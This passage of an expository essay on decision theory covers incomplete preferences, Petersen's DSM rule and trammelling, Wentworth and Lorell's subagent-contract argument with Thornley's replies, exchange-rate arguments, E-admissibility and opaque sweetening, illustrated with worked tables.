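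Clause (b) only selects among plans that have passed clause (a), so it never makes the agent act against its current preferences. It also can't leave the agent with nothing to choose, as the memory rule did when the travel firm cancelled the two best holidays, because it rejects a plan only if one with a better record is still available.

Clause (b) does make the agent's past matter, however, so DSM conflicts with Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, just as the memory rule does.

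### Three ways of treating one's own future choices

A choice rule doesn't tell an agent what to assume about its own later choices. Petersen gives results for three principles, because decision theorists have not settled on one:

- A naive agent picks the best plan from where it stands and starts on it. At each later point it looks ahead again and may change its mind.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later, working backwards from the end of the tree, and considers only plans that it would actually carry out.
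- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it later comes to a point where it would prefer to do something else.

A version of Newcomb's problem shows how naive, sophisticated and resolute agents differ. Suppose a very accurate predictor puts $1 million in a glass box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the money, would take that box and leave another containing $1,000. A naive agent plans to leave the $1,000, because that makes the million likely, but takes both boxes if it sees the million. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both, so it does not consider leaving the $1,000 a plan it can carry out. A resolute agent plans to leave the $1,000 and then leaves it.

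### A tree without chance

In a tree with no chance events, a naive agent that follows DSM is consistent over time. A plan that is permissible now stays permissible for as long as the agent follows it, and any plan the agent finds permissible later was also permissible before.

The proof relies on Set Contraction, a property Bradley discusses for strong maximality and other rules. Under this property, an option that is permissible on a menu remains permissible when other options are removed. Let M be the set of plans that are permissible at the start.

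1. Suppose a plan in M is still available later. The agent's moves have only taken plans away, so by Set Contraction this plan passes clause (a). It also passes clause (b), because no plan can have had a better record than one that was permissible from the start.
2. Suppose a plan outside M is still available. It may pass clause (a) if every plan that ruled it out has gone. But as long as a plan in M is also available, it fails clause (b).
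3. The agent starts by following a plan in M, so after its first move at least one plan in M is still available. By the previous two steps, it must again follow a plan in M, and the same reasoning applies at every later point.

At each point, the permissible plans are exactly the members of M that the agent can still carry out. The agent can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. This makes it opportunistic, since it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. The guarantee assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If it takes a branch that contains no plan in M, the best it can do from there may be something it would never have planned.

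The agent doesn't have to follow the particular plan it had in mind. Suppose it can stop and receive A, or go on and choose between A+ and B. It goes on, intending to take B. When it reaches that choice, it may take A+ instead, because both plans were in M.

DSM restricts the agent very little in such trees. When preferences are transitive, it excludes a plan only if the agent prefers another available plan, so any rule that allowed more plans would allow a sure loss. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen's *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* looks for the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

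### Adding chance

Petersen proves that the naive agent is also consistent when the tree contains chance events, under three assumptions:

- Material Planning: the agent evaluates a plan by what it would do in each contingency, weighted by how likely that contingency is. One plan is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every utility function in the agent's set.
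- Preference Stability: moving through the tree does not change how the agent compares two plans.
- Plan-Independent Probabilities: the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The last assumption holds for a coin toss but fails for the predictor with the glass box. Gaps don't cause the naive agent's change of mind there, since an agent with complete preferences would also change its mind. Clause (b) can't prevent the change, because the agent strictly prefers to take both boxes once the money is there.

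If a plan has the agent do something on heads that is worse than another option available on heads, replacing that step with the better option raises the plan's expected value under every utility function, so the original plan is not permissible. This argument depends on the assumption that the replacement leaves the chance of heads unchanged. If the replacement made a good outcome less likely, the revised plan could be worse overall.

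In an example with gaps, the agent faces a tree where it can stop and receive A, or go on and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between A+ and B. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between A and B. The table gives the expected value of each of the five plans under u₁ and u₂, the two utility functions from the earlier example, which differ only in the value they assign to B.

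| Plan | u₁ | u₂ | Permissible? | Ranking without ties that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and take A | 2 | 2 | No | None |
| A+ on heads, A on tails | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |
| A+ on heads, B on tails | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| B on heads, A on tails | 1 | 3 | No | None |
| B on heads, B on tails | 0 | 4 | Yes | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |

The agent is not permitted to plan to take B on heads and A on tails, even though each choice is acceptable by itself, because it could plan to take A+ on heads and B on tails instead. Both plans give it an even chance of B, but the other half of the time the second plan gives it A+ and the first gives it only A. The second plan is better however the agent might come to rank B.

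For its later choices to agree with this, the agent should take A on tails only if it would have taken A+ on heads. What it may do therefore depends on an intention it never had a chance to act on. An observer would see only what the agent did after the coin landed, not what it would have done had the coin landed the other way, so they could not tell whether the agent had respected the restriction.

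### Why sophisticated agents need DSM

Sophisticated agents plan by backward induction. They first work out what they would pick at the last choice, then take that as given when they consider the choice before it. But if the last choice is between A+ and B, an agent with a preferential gap between them has no single answer to take as given.

In 1995 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a way round this, which *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* adopts. The agent splits the problem into parts, each assuming a different solution to the unresolved choice, and compares the results. Suppose it can stop with A or go on to choose between A+ and B. If it assumes it would later take A+, it goes on. If it assumes it would take B, it may stop with A or go on to B. When it compares A+, A and B, it discards A.

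Petersen proves that backward induction with splitting can still fail to make an agent opportunistic if the agent chooses by plain strong maximality. Petersen (2024) gave a related result in an Oxford seminar, for ordinary maximality and preferences without cycles. The failure occurs because backward induction compares options locally, while strong maximality violates Set Expansion, the condition that if two options are both permissible on a small menu, a larger menu should permit both or neither.

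Bradley thinks that if an agent has incomplete preferences, adding A+, which it prefers to A but not to B, to a menu of A and B should rule out A but not B. Under such a rule, an agent that compares only A and B can choose A, even though it would reject A if it compared all three options.

The single-souring pump shows one way this can cause a loss. Splitting prevents the agent from planning to end with A−. But if the agent makes the first swap and then solves the rest of the tree afresh, it compares only B and A− and may take either.

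If preferences are not transitive, even the agent's initial plan can be bad. Suppose the teacher who treats overlapping scores as a draw has three new students.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 80–90 | 65–85 |
| Eve | 60–70 | 80–90 |
| Fay | 65–85 | 60–70 |

Dan beats Eve in maths and draws with her in English, so the teacher prefers Dan to Eve. Eve draws with Fay in maths and beats her in English, so the teacher prefers Eve to Fay. Dan and Fay draw in both subjects, and the teacher makes no comparison between them. These preferences are Suzumura consistent.

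The teacher may give a prize to Fay today, or wait until tomorrow and choose between Dan and Eve. Working backwards, she sees that she would choose Dan tomorrow, with no tie to split. She then compares Fay with Dan, finds a gap, and concludes that she may give Fay the prize. Yet she prefers Eve to Fay and could have chosen Eve. She overlooks this because she ruled Eve out before comparing Eve with Fay.

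DSM avoids both failures. In the money pump, clause (b) rules out A− because of its record. In the prize case, clause (a) applies to all three plans at the start, so the Eve plan eliminates the Fay plan and the Dan plan eliminates the Eve plan. Petersen proves that backward induction based on DSM always reaches a strongly maximal outcome when there is no uncertainty. With chance events, it keeps choices consistent over time even if probabilities depend on the agent's later plans, as they do with the predictor. It still requires Material Planning and Preference Stability.

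### Resolute agents

No such proof is needed for resolute agents, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another from their earlier point of view. In discussions of AI alignment, an informal version of this principle is often called "updatelessness".

Critics doubt that anyone could keep to a plan in this way. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), which credits the idea of resolute choice to Edward McClennen's 1990 work, identifies its psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem. The paper treats an agent making a series of choices as a series of selves. The selves arrive at sophisticated choice without cooperating, so each has its own reason to do its part. Resolute choice requires them to cooperate, and any cooperation makes a choice depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach.

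The difference between resolute agents and naive agents that follow DSM matters for trammelling. In the earlier example, the agent declines A and goes on, intending to take B rather than A+. If it is resolute, it has to take B when it gets there, whereas a naive agent may still take A+. Both avoid losses, but only the resolute agent loses an undominated option by adopting a plan.

### Petersen and Chen on known trees

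Petersen wrote the next part of his argument with Eric Chen. They claim that an agent that follows DSM cannot be trammelled when it knows its decision tree, and they begin with two examples.

Suppose an agent with a preferential gap between A and B chooses A, then gets the same offer again. If it foresaw the later offers, it doesn't have to keep choosing A. Those offers were part of the tree it started with, and every path through that tree ends in A or B, so every plan is permissible, including those that take A at first and B later. DSM restricts the outcomes the agent may reach but not how it gets to them.

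The other example is structured like the single-souring pump. The agent can take A, or go on and choose between B and A−. If it goes on, it must take B, and its behaviour then fits only rankings that place B at least as high as A. By going on, it seems to have filled a gap in its preferences. Petersen and Chen reply that A− was never permissible, as anyone who knew the agent's preferences could have worked out before it moved. The agent is therefore no more restricted at the second choice than at the first.

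The paper compares this agent to the mule that cannot rank hay and water. The mule's path is predictable only because it is following a choice it already made freely.

The mule will presumably get hungry and thirsty again after it reaches the hay. If it considered those later choices possible, its tree already included them as continuations that might or might not happen, and its plan already specifies what to do in each case. An agent that is unsure about the shape of its tree can likewise represent its doubts as chance events in a larger tree. Petersen and Chen conclude that the only trammelling that can occur was "already baked into the initial choice of plans". The argument does not cover continuations to which the agent gave zero credence, which Petersen addresses separately.

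Petersen describes this as a conceptual argument and asks readers to evaluate it as one. The consistency theorems show that a naive agent in a tree without chance loses a plan from M only by moving to a node from which that plan can't be reached. No theorem can establish that a restriction present from the start should not count as trammelling, since that claim depends on counting whole plans rather than the options on each menu.

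### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth thinks that the argument in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defines the problem away. He and David Lorell had earlier argued that gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. As he describes DSM in a comment on the paper, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the very beginning, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. In his view, the rule just moves all the trammelling to the first moment.

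Wentworth thinks Petersen's defence has the same form as admitting that an agent's preferences will become complete over time, but denying that this is trammelling on the grounds that nobody knows in advance which complete preferences it will end up with. That would be a poor defence. Wentworth cares about what the agent actually does, not what else it was once allowed to do.

The coin-toss tree illustrates his point well. Its three permissible plans match the three rankings without ties that keep the agent's preference for A+ over A, so when the agent picks a plan, it in effect picks one of those rankings.

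Petersen replies that this misdescribes the agent even at the first moment. An agent that takes B from a menu of A+, A and B hasn't come to prefer B to A+, since it might take A+ if it faced the same menu again. Likewise, picking a plan doesn't shrink the set of plans that are permissible at the start.

If collapse means a loss of permissible options, Petersen has the stronger argument, because picking one permissible plan does not make the others impermissible. Wentworth's description of an agent that locks in a plan also fits a resolute agent better than a naive one, which can switch to any other permissible plan that it can still carry out.

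If collapse means that the agent's behaviour fits a single ranking, Wentworth is right about decision trees without chance nodes. But any agent that avoids dominated outcomes behaves this way, so the behaviour is little evidence that the gaps in the agent's preferences have gone.

It is harder to decide between them on whether anyone could detect the gaps. Petersen's reply relies on what the agent might do if it faced the same menu again. Yet he and Chen also argue that later choices the agent foresees are part of one large tree. An agent that plans its whole life as a single tree never faces the menu on a separate second occasion. It will coordinate its choices and may avoid the combinations that would reveal a gap, as the agent that chose between A and B+ and then between A+ and B did. To detect the gap, an observer might have to compare several copies of the agent, or restart it and let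 it plan again. Wentworth himself remarks that there are many more ways to reveal an agent's preferences if we ask what it would do under different circumstances.

Another commenter on the paper asks why anyone would build an agent with gaps if one with complete preferences could have behaved the same way. An agent with complete preferences could match any single run in a tree without chance. But it could not match a set of runs in which the DSM agent took A+ over B+ on one run and B over A+ on another, unless the designer gave it a new ranking for each run. If the DSM agent always broke deadlocks in the same way, however, the two agents might behave identically.

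### Trading A for B to reach A+

Another exchange in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concerns an agent that holds A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+. A commenter argues that if the agent foresees both trades, it has to trade A for B, because otherwise it passes up a certain gain.

Petersen answers that DSM permits the agent to end up with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory, and the agent prefers neither to the other. The commenter points out that the agent still has to make the first trade, A for B, because DSM doesn't permit it to end up with A. The prospect of A+ makes the agent reliably choose B over A despite the gap between them, much as a group of bargaining subagents might.

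Both descriptions are correct.

| Available trades | Outcomes DSM permits | First trade |
|---|---|---|
| A for B only | A or B | Optional |
| A for B, then B for A+ | B or A+ | Mandatory |

By Petersen's definition, the agent in the second row has not been trammelled. It may not keep A because the tree now contains A+, and it could not choose A from a single menu of A, B and A+ either. Its earlier choices did not cause the restriction. It also still has a gap between A and B. If the trade for A+ were removed before the agent started, it could keep A again.

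But someone who saw only the first trade would find it hard to distinguish this agent from one that prefers B to A, because the agent would make that trade every time. To find the preferential gap between A and B, an observer would need to know that A+ was available later and test the agent without that option.

The commenter suggests that the agent could use its starting point to choose between incomparable outcomes. If it never traded without a reason, it would go from A through B to A+ when it started with A, but would keep B when it started with B. DSM allows this habit but doesn't require it. The habit stops the agent from switching between incomparable outcomes for no reason, but the agent would still go through B to get from A to A+, which was the behaviour that worried the commenter.

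The agent might even have to pay to make the first trade. Suppose A+ is A with an extra $50, and trading A for B costs $10. If the agent makes both trades, it ends up with A and an extra $40, which it prefers to A alone. So DSM still forbids it to keep A, and it must pay the $10. If small sums of money don't give it a preference between A and B, it may then stop at B and never collect the A+ that made the payment mandatory.

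## Contracts, lotteries and a single exchange rate between goals

The comparison between an agent with gaps in its preferences and a group of bargaining subagents comes from John Wentworth. In 2019 he described such an agent as a committee that acts only when every member agrees. In one of his examples, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it won't swap either topping for the other, because one member would veto the trade.

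Each member has a complete ranking, so the gap exists only in the committee's joint preferences. Two members could have the functions u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example, which disagree only about B. Under the veto rule, the committee would then swap A for A+ but would keep whichever of A and B it already had, whereas maximality would allow a swap between them in either direction.

Wentworth applied this picture to financial markets. Traders would never all agree to move wealth from some of them to others, so a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth. He concluded that nobody could exploit such a market even though it maximised no utility function. He changed his mind after Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, argued that the traders could make contracts with each other. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs part of the dispute,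 including a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit in advance to a more complete ranking, because it would then do better even by its original preferences.

### A contract about pizza

In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

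| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either topping and David likes it more than either. Mushroom therefore corresponds to A, pepperoni to A+ and anchovy to B.

The friends get three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Together they would then rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

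Whether both gain from this depends on how often each trade comes up. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, which makes 125 equally likely series of offers. The table shows how many end with each topping, and its last column is an average.

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives his up | Both give theirs up | Randomised contract |
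|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

If only John gives up his veto, the friends eat more anchovy, and he is worse off. If both John and David give up their vetoes, they eat slightly less anchovy than they would without a contract. David still gains on balance here, but he would lose if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy.

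Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw at the signing. John always gives up his veto, and the draw decides whether David gives up his. If David's chance of giving it up is 7/9, the average for anchovy is 28 − 9 × 7/9 = 21, the same as without a contract. Overall, the contract only moves 6 chances in 125 from mushroom to pepperoni, which both friends prefer.

### Strong incompleteness

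Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between some third option and either of them. A+, A and B fit this pattern, which the sweetening test is used to detect.

They argue that such an agent can always gain from a randomised contract, which adds a preference for B over A with one probability and a preference for A+ over B with another. Raising the first probability makes B a more common result, and raising the second makes it less common. Suppose both probabilities start at 1. If B is then less common than it was without the contract, the agent lowers the probability of preferring A+ to B. If B is more common, it lowers the probability of preferring B to A. Because the frequency of B changes continuously, some value of the lowered probability restores it exactly. The contract then leaves B as common as before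 and replaces some A outcomes with A+.

Preferences can also have gaps without being strongly incomplete. This happens in the pizza case if the draw lets David keep his veto. The friends still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but they now rank both below sausage and above mushroom. A utility function can therefore give the two toppings the same number without contradicting any preference.

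Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. The agent could gain from further contracts until no such preferences remain, at which point it acts as a utility maximiser. In their words, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They present this as an intuitive argument for others to make rigorous.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* doubts that the contract goes far enough. Suppose the only offers are to swap A for B and to swap B for A+, and they arrive at random, with the second three times as common as the first. By the commenter's calculation, the contract would make the agent always swap A for B but swap B for A+ only a third of the time. If each offer came once, in that order, the agent would still miss A+ two times out of three. The reply is that the contract is meant to show only that some completion beats keeping the gaps, and the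 agent may find a better completion than this one.

### What the contract argument assumes

The post names several conditions that the argument needs:

- The subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and admit that it is odd. It would make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process chose the preferences of a short-sighted agent.
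- The worth of a pizza doesn't depend on what the friends could later swap it for. If many vegetarians wanted to trade sausage for mushroom, John and David would value mushroom for that reason, and would value it less as time ran out. The contract would then have to be a policy that changes with time and information.
- The subagents expect the same offers. If John and David disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no probabilities that suited them both, though they might be able to bet on their disagreement.
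- They can make any contract they like, and their bargaining doesn't break down.

The last condition is hard to meet. Commenters point out that contracts may be expensive, and that rational traders with private information cannot always reach an efficient deal. One commenter imagines John and David dying on a desert island when a boat arrives with room for one of them. Neither would agree to give the other the place.

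The same commenter suggests that some choices are irreversible, so the later trade that would compensate one side never comes. Wentworth accepts that his argument is weaker if the agent has no chance of being offered a particular trade. The agent could still add a preference about that trade, but it would never act on that preference, so it would be indifferent between adding it and leaving the gap in its preferences.

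Economists often deny that a single utility maximiser could represent a whole market. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if the economists are right, and the argument does hold for markets, the traders would gain from a contract that completed the market's preferences, and a third party could make money by arranging it.

### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that the argument considers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, which he calls the myopic veto rule. An agent that follows the caprice rule and foresees the swaps from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni never keeps mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, so it gains nothing from a contract that turns mushroom into pepperoni.

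If the agent doesn't foresee the second swap, it may keep mushroom and miss out on pepperoni. But then it doesn't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

That leaves the case of a far-sighted designer and a short-sighted agent. Thornley agrees that completing the agent's preferences can help there, but says this does not vindicate the usual claim that advanced agents will complete their own preferences to avoid losses. Nor does it always help. Suppose the agent will face one of two trees:

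- In one, it can take A, or take B and then get the chance to swap it for A+. Taking A is a mistake.
- In the other, it can take B, or take A and then get the chance to swap it for B+. Taking B is a mistake.

If the trees are equally likely and look the same to the agent at the start, it has an even chance of making a mistake whatever it does, so giving it a preference between A and B does not change that chance. If the tree with A+ has a probability of 0.6, a preference for B lowers the chance of a mistake to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use caprice.

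Wentworth answered that foresight isn't enough, because caprice also requires the agent to know which trades it will be offered. When John and David are offered anchovy for mushroom, they don't yet know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. He thinks this problem is hard to see in small decision trees because many trades have no chance of happening in them. He also noticed that the agents in Thornley's counterexamples are indifferent to losing their gaps, rather than preferring to keep them.

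Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B, and would then have an even chance of being offered A+ for B. If it would accept A+, swapping A for B gives it an even chance of ending up with A+ or B. With the earlier numbers, that lottery is worth 1.5 under u₁ and 3.5 under u₂, while A is worth 2 under both. Neither option is better under both functions, so the agent has a gap between them and may keep A.

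A commenter objected that keeping A is still a mistake, because swapping it for B never leads to anything worse and sometimes leads to something better. If the agent would have been offered A+ after the swap, it has A when it could have had A+. If not, it has A when it could have had B, which is neither better nor worse.

Thornley points out that the principle behind this objection leads to cyclic preferences, although it sounds harmless. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives a short example with three equally likely states.

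| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 in State 1, and there is a gap between them in the other two states. By the commenter's principle, the agent must prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. For the same reason it must prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1.

Thornley's reply rebuts the claim that agents with gaps must complete their preferences or suffer avoidable losses, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that the gaps will last. He concedes that an agent may not mind losing them, which he calls a serious limitation. If an agent has a gap between A and B and comes to prefer A, it will start to choose A every time, and that isn't worse by its present preferences. Timothy L. Williamson has argued that such an agent would often want to keep its gaps,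 because closing them would change its choices between other options in ways it now considers bad. Thornley wasn't convinced by the short version of this argument and hadn't yet read the longer one.

### One exchange rate for every trade

A stronger version of the contract argument doesn't depend on vetoes or short-sightedness. Suppose an agent values a bundle of two goods, x and y, at wx + (1 − w)y, where w is the weight it puts on x. The agent has no settled exchange rate between the goods and considers any w from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable. It prefers one bundle to another only if the first is worth at least as much at every w in that range and more at some.

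The agent knows that it will get two offers and may accept either, both or neither:

- Offer 1 gives it 1.5 units of x in exchange for 1 unit of y. This is worth 1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1, which is positive when w is above 0.4.
- Offer 2 gives it 0.8 units of y in exchange for 1 unit of x. This is worth 0.8(1 − w) − w = 0.8 − 1.8w, which is positive when w is below about 0.444.

Both cut-offs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so the agent prefers neither accepting nor refusing either offer on its own. Accepting both gives it 0.5 units of x for 0.2 units of y, which is worth 0.7w − 0.2. This is positive whenever w is above about 0.286, which includes the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent must therefore accept at least one of the offers.

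| Plan | Worth at w = 0.3 | Worth at w = 0.42 | Worth at w = 0.7 | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Accept only Offer 2 | 0.26 | 0.044 | −0.46 | Below 0.4 |
| Accept both | 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.29 | Between 0.4 and 0.444 |
| Accept only Offer 1 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Above 0.444 |

Refusing Offer 1 makes sense only if w is at most 0.4, and refusing Offer 2 makes sense only if w is at least 0.444. An agent that refuses both is using two exchange rates at once, and so misses a sure gain. Each of the other three plans is consistent with a single fixed exchange rate.

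More offers make the implied exchange rate more precise. Suppose the agent knows it will get 39 offers, each with a different value of c, from 0.31 to 0.69 in steps of 0.01. Each offer gives it 1 − c units of x in exchange for c units of y. If the agent puts weight w on x and 1 − w on y, accepting is worth w − c. An agent that accepts the offer at c = 0.5 but refuses the one at c = 0.4 could do the reverse and have 0.1 units more of both goods. To avoid this kind of mistake, it has to accept every offer up to some value of c and refuse every offer above it. Only 40 of the roughly 550 billion ways to respond to the 39 offers do this. Apart from accepting every offer and refusing every offer, each of the 40 is best for a range of w only 0.01 wide.

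Thornley's reply to the contract argument doesn't help here, because this agent foresees every offer and compares whole plans. Caprice and DSM would both require it to choose one of the 40. Anyone who watched it respond to all the offers could describe its behaviour very accurately with a single exchange rate.

However, the agent's preferences don't determine which of the 40 it should choose. In the case with two offers, all three surviving plans are permissible at the start. If the agent refuses Offer 1, it has to accept Offer 2, but it could have worked this out beforehand. Whether that counts as trammelling depends on whether Wentworth is right to object that planning merely moves the loss of freedom to the start, which is disputed.

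The agent could also use one exchange rate this week and another next week if it plans the weeks separately. Suppose it accepts only Offer 2 this week and only Offer 1 next week. Over the two weeks it gains 0.5 units of x and loses 0.2 units of y. If it had planned both weeks together, it would have seen that accepting both offers each week doubles this worthwhile trade, gaining 1 unit of x and losing 0.4 units of y. Planning further ahead therefore makes the agent apply the same exchange rate to more of its choices, but doesn't determine that rate.

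The pizza contract sets an exchange rate too, between John's satisfaction and David's. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* makes the connection through a theorem by John Harsanyi. If the members of a group and the group itself all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Let w be the weight on John's utility and 1 − w the weight on David's:

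- If w is below 1/3, anchovy ranks above pepperoni and mushroom, as David would like.
- If w is between 1/3 and 2/3, anchovy ranks between them, as in the contract where both friends give up their vetoes.
- If w is above 2/3, anchovy ranks below both, as John would like.

These are the three ways to complete the friends' preferences without ties. The theorem requires some set of weights but doesn't specify which, so the friends would still have to bargain over them.

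### What a coin flip adds

All the surviving plans in the last example fit some exchange rate, but this isn't true of every set of options. Suppose the same agent can choose one of three bundles: 1 unit of x, written (1, 0); 1 unit of y, written (0, 1); or 0.4 units of each, written (0.4, 0.4). The third is worth 0.4 whatever w is.

| Option | Worth at w = 0.3 | Worth at w = 0.5 | Worth at w = 0.7 |
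|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent prefers neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) to (0.4, 0.4), because (1, 0) is worth less than (0.4, 0.4) when w is 0.3, and (0, 1) is worth less when w is 0.7. Maximality therefore permits all three bundles. But (0.4, 0.4) is never the best of them, since at every w either (1, 0) or (0, 1) is worth at least 0.5. An agent that chose (0.4, 0.4) would avoid every sure loss among the three bundles without acting on any single w.

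If the agent may also flip a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the flip has an expected worth of 0.5 at every w. It therefore always beats (0.4, 0.4), which maximality no longer permits. Maximality still permits (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it also permits the coin flip.

E-admissibility, a rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi recommended, excludes (0.4, 0.4) even without a coin. The original rule is for agents with several probability functions, and it permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one of them (*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, 2022). Here exchange rates replace the probability functions. Maximality compares an option with one rival at a time and may use a different w for each comparison, whereas E-admissibility requires a single w at which the option beats or equals all its rivals. Maximality therefore permits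 every option that E-admissibility permits, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Cailloux and Destercke point out that E-admissibility only selects a set of options and doesn't produce an incomplete ranking of them. When the menu contains (0.4, 0.4) and just one of the other two bundles, it permits both options. It rejects (0.4, 0.4) only when all three bundles are available, even though the agent prefers neither of the others to it.

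According to *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), the two rules agree when the agent can randomise freely among its options. So if the agent can randomise and judges lotteries by their expected worth, every plan it may choose is best at some w. If it can't randomise, maximality may allow plans that are not best at any w. These plans still fit some complete ranking, but not one that trades the goods at a constant rate.

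Because of the coin flip, the argument also depends on how an agent with gaps should rank lotteries. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. The consumer has no preference between keeping their fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping their fruit and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin flip between the two trades gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would like. The agent with w between 0.3 and 0.7 would also have these preferences, because each trade is worth 2.2 at one end of the range and −0.2 at the other, while the coin flip is worth 1 at every w.

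Lederman thinks there is a good case against preferring the coin flip. The consumer will end up with the result of one trade or the other, not the average of the two, and they prefer neither result to what they have. He generalizes this into a principle called Negative Dominance, under which an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) fails this test against (0.4, 0.4), so an agent that accepts the principle may still choose (0.4, 0.4).

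Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the Independence axiom of expected utility theory when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. Independence requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another still prefers the first when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and shows that a theory can be consistent without full Independence.

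Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. They imagine a job that offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts could reasonably prefer the certain package to the coin flip, even if they didn't prefer it to either of the coin flip's possible outcomes. This seems right for such a person. But people who find 5 days of holiday intolerable don't value holidays in proportion to their number, so intuitions about the example may be less reliable than they seem.

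### Opaque sweetening

Negative Dominance allows an agent to rank some other lotteries over incomparable outcomes. The best-known case is Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening, in which a fair coin determines the outcome of two gambles and the agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B+ | A+ |

However the coin lands, the agent won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain gamble's. Yet the sweetened gamble offers better outcomes with the same probabilities, since it gives an even chance of A+ or B+, while the plain one gives an even chance of A or B.

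Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gamble is at least as likely as the second to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. It doesn't matter which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, allows the agent not to prefer a gamble if, in every state, it could reasonably lack a preference for that gamble's outcome over the other's.

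An agent that judges gambles by expected value under a set of utility functions follows stochastic dominance. Suppose that in the earlier example B+ is worth 1 under u₁ and 5 under u₂. The plain gamble then has an expected value of 1 under u₁ and 3 under u₂, while the sweetened gamble has 2 and 4, so the agent prefers the sweetened gamble.

The main argument for Statewise Maximality is that the agent already knows what it would think with full information. Once it saw how the coin landed, it would have no preference for the sweetened gamble's outcome, so it seems free to have none now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that people can't always adopt the attitudes they know they will have later. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. After the coin lands, the agent will certainly prefer one gamble's result to the other's, but beforehand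 it should be indifferent between the gambles.

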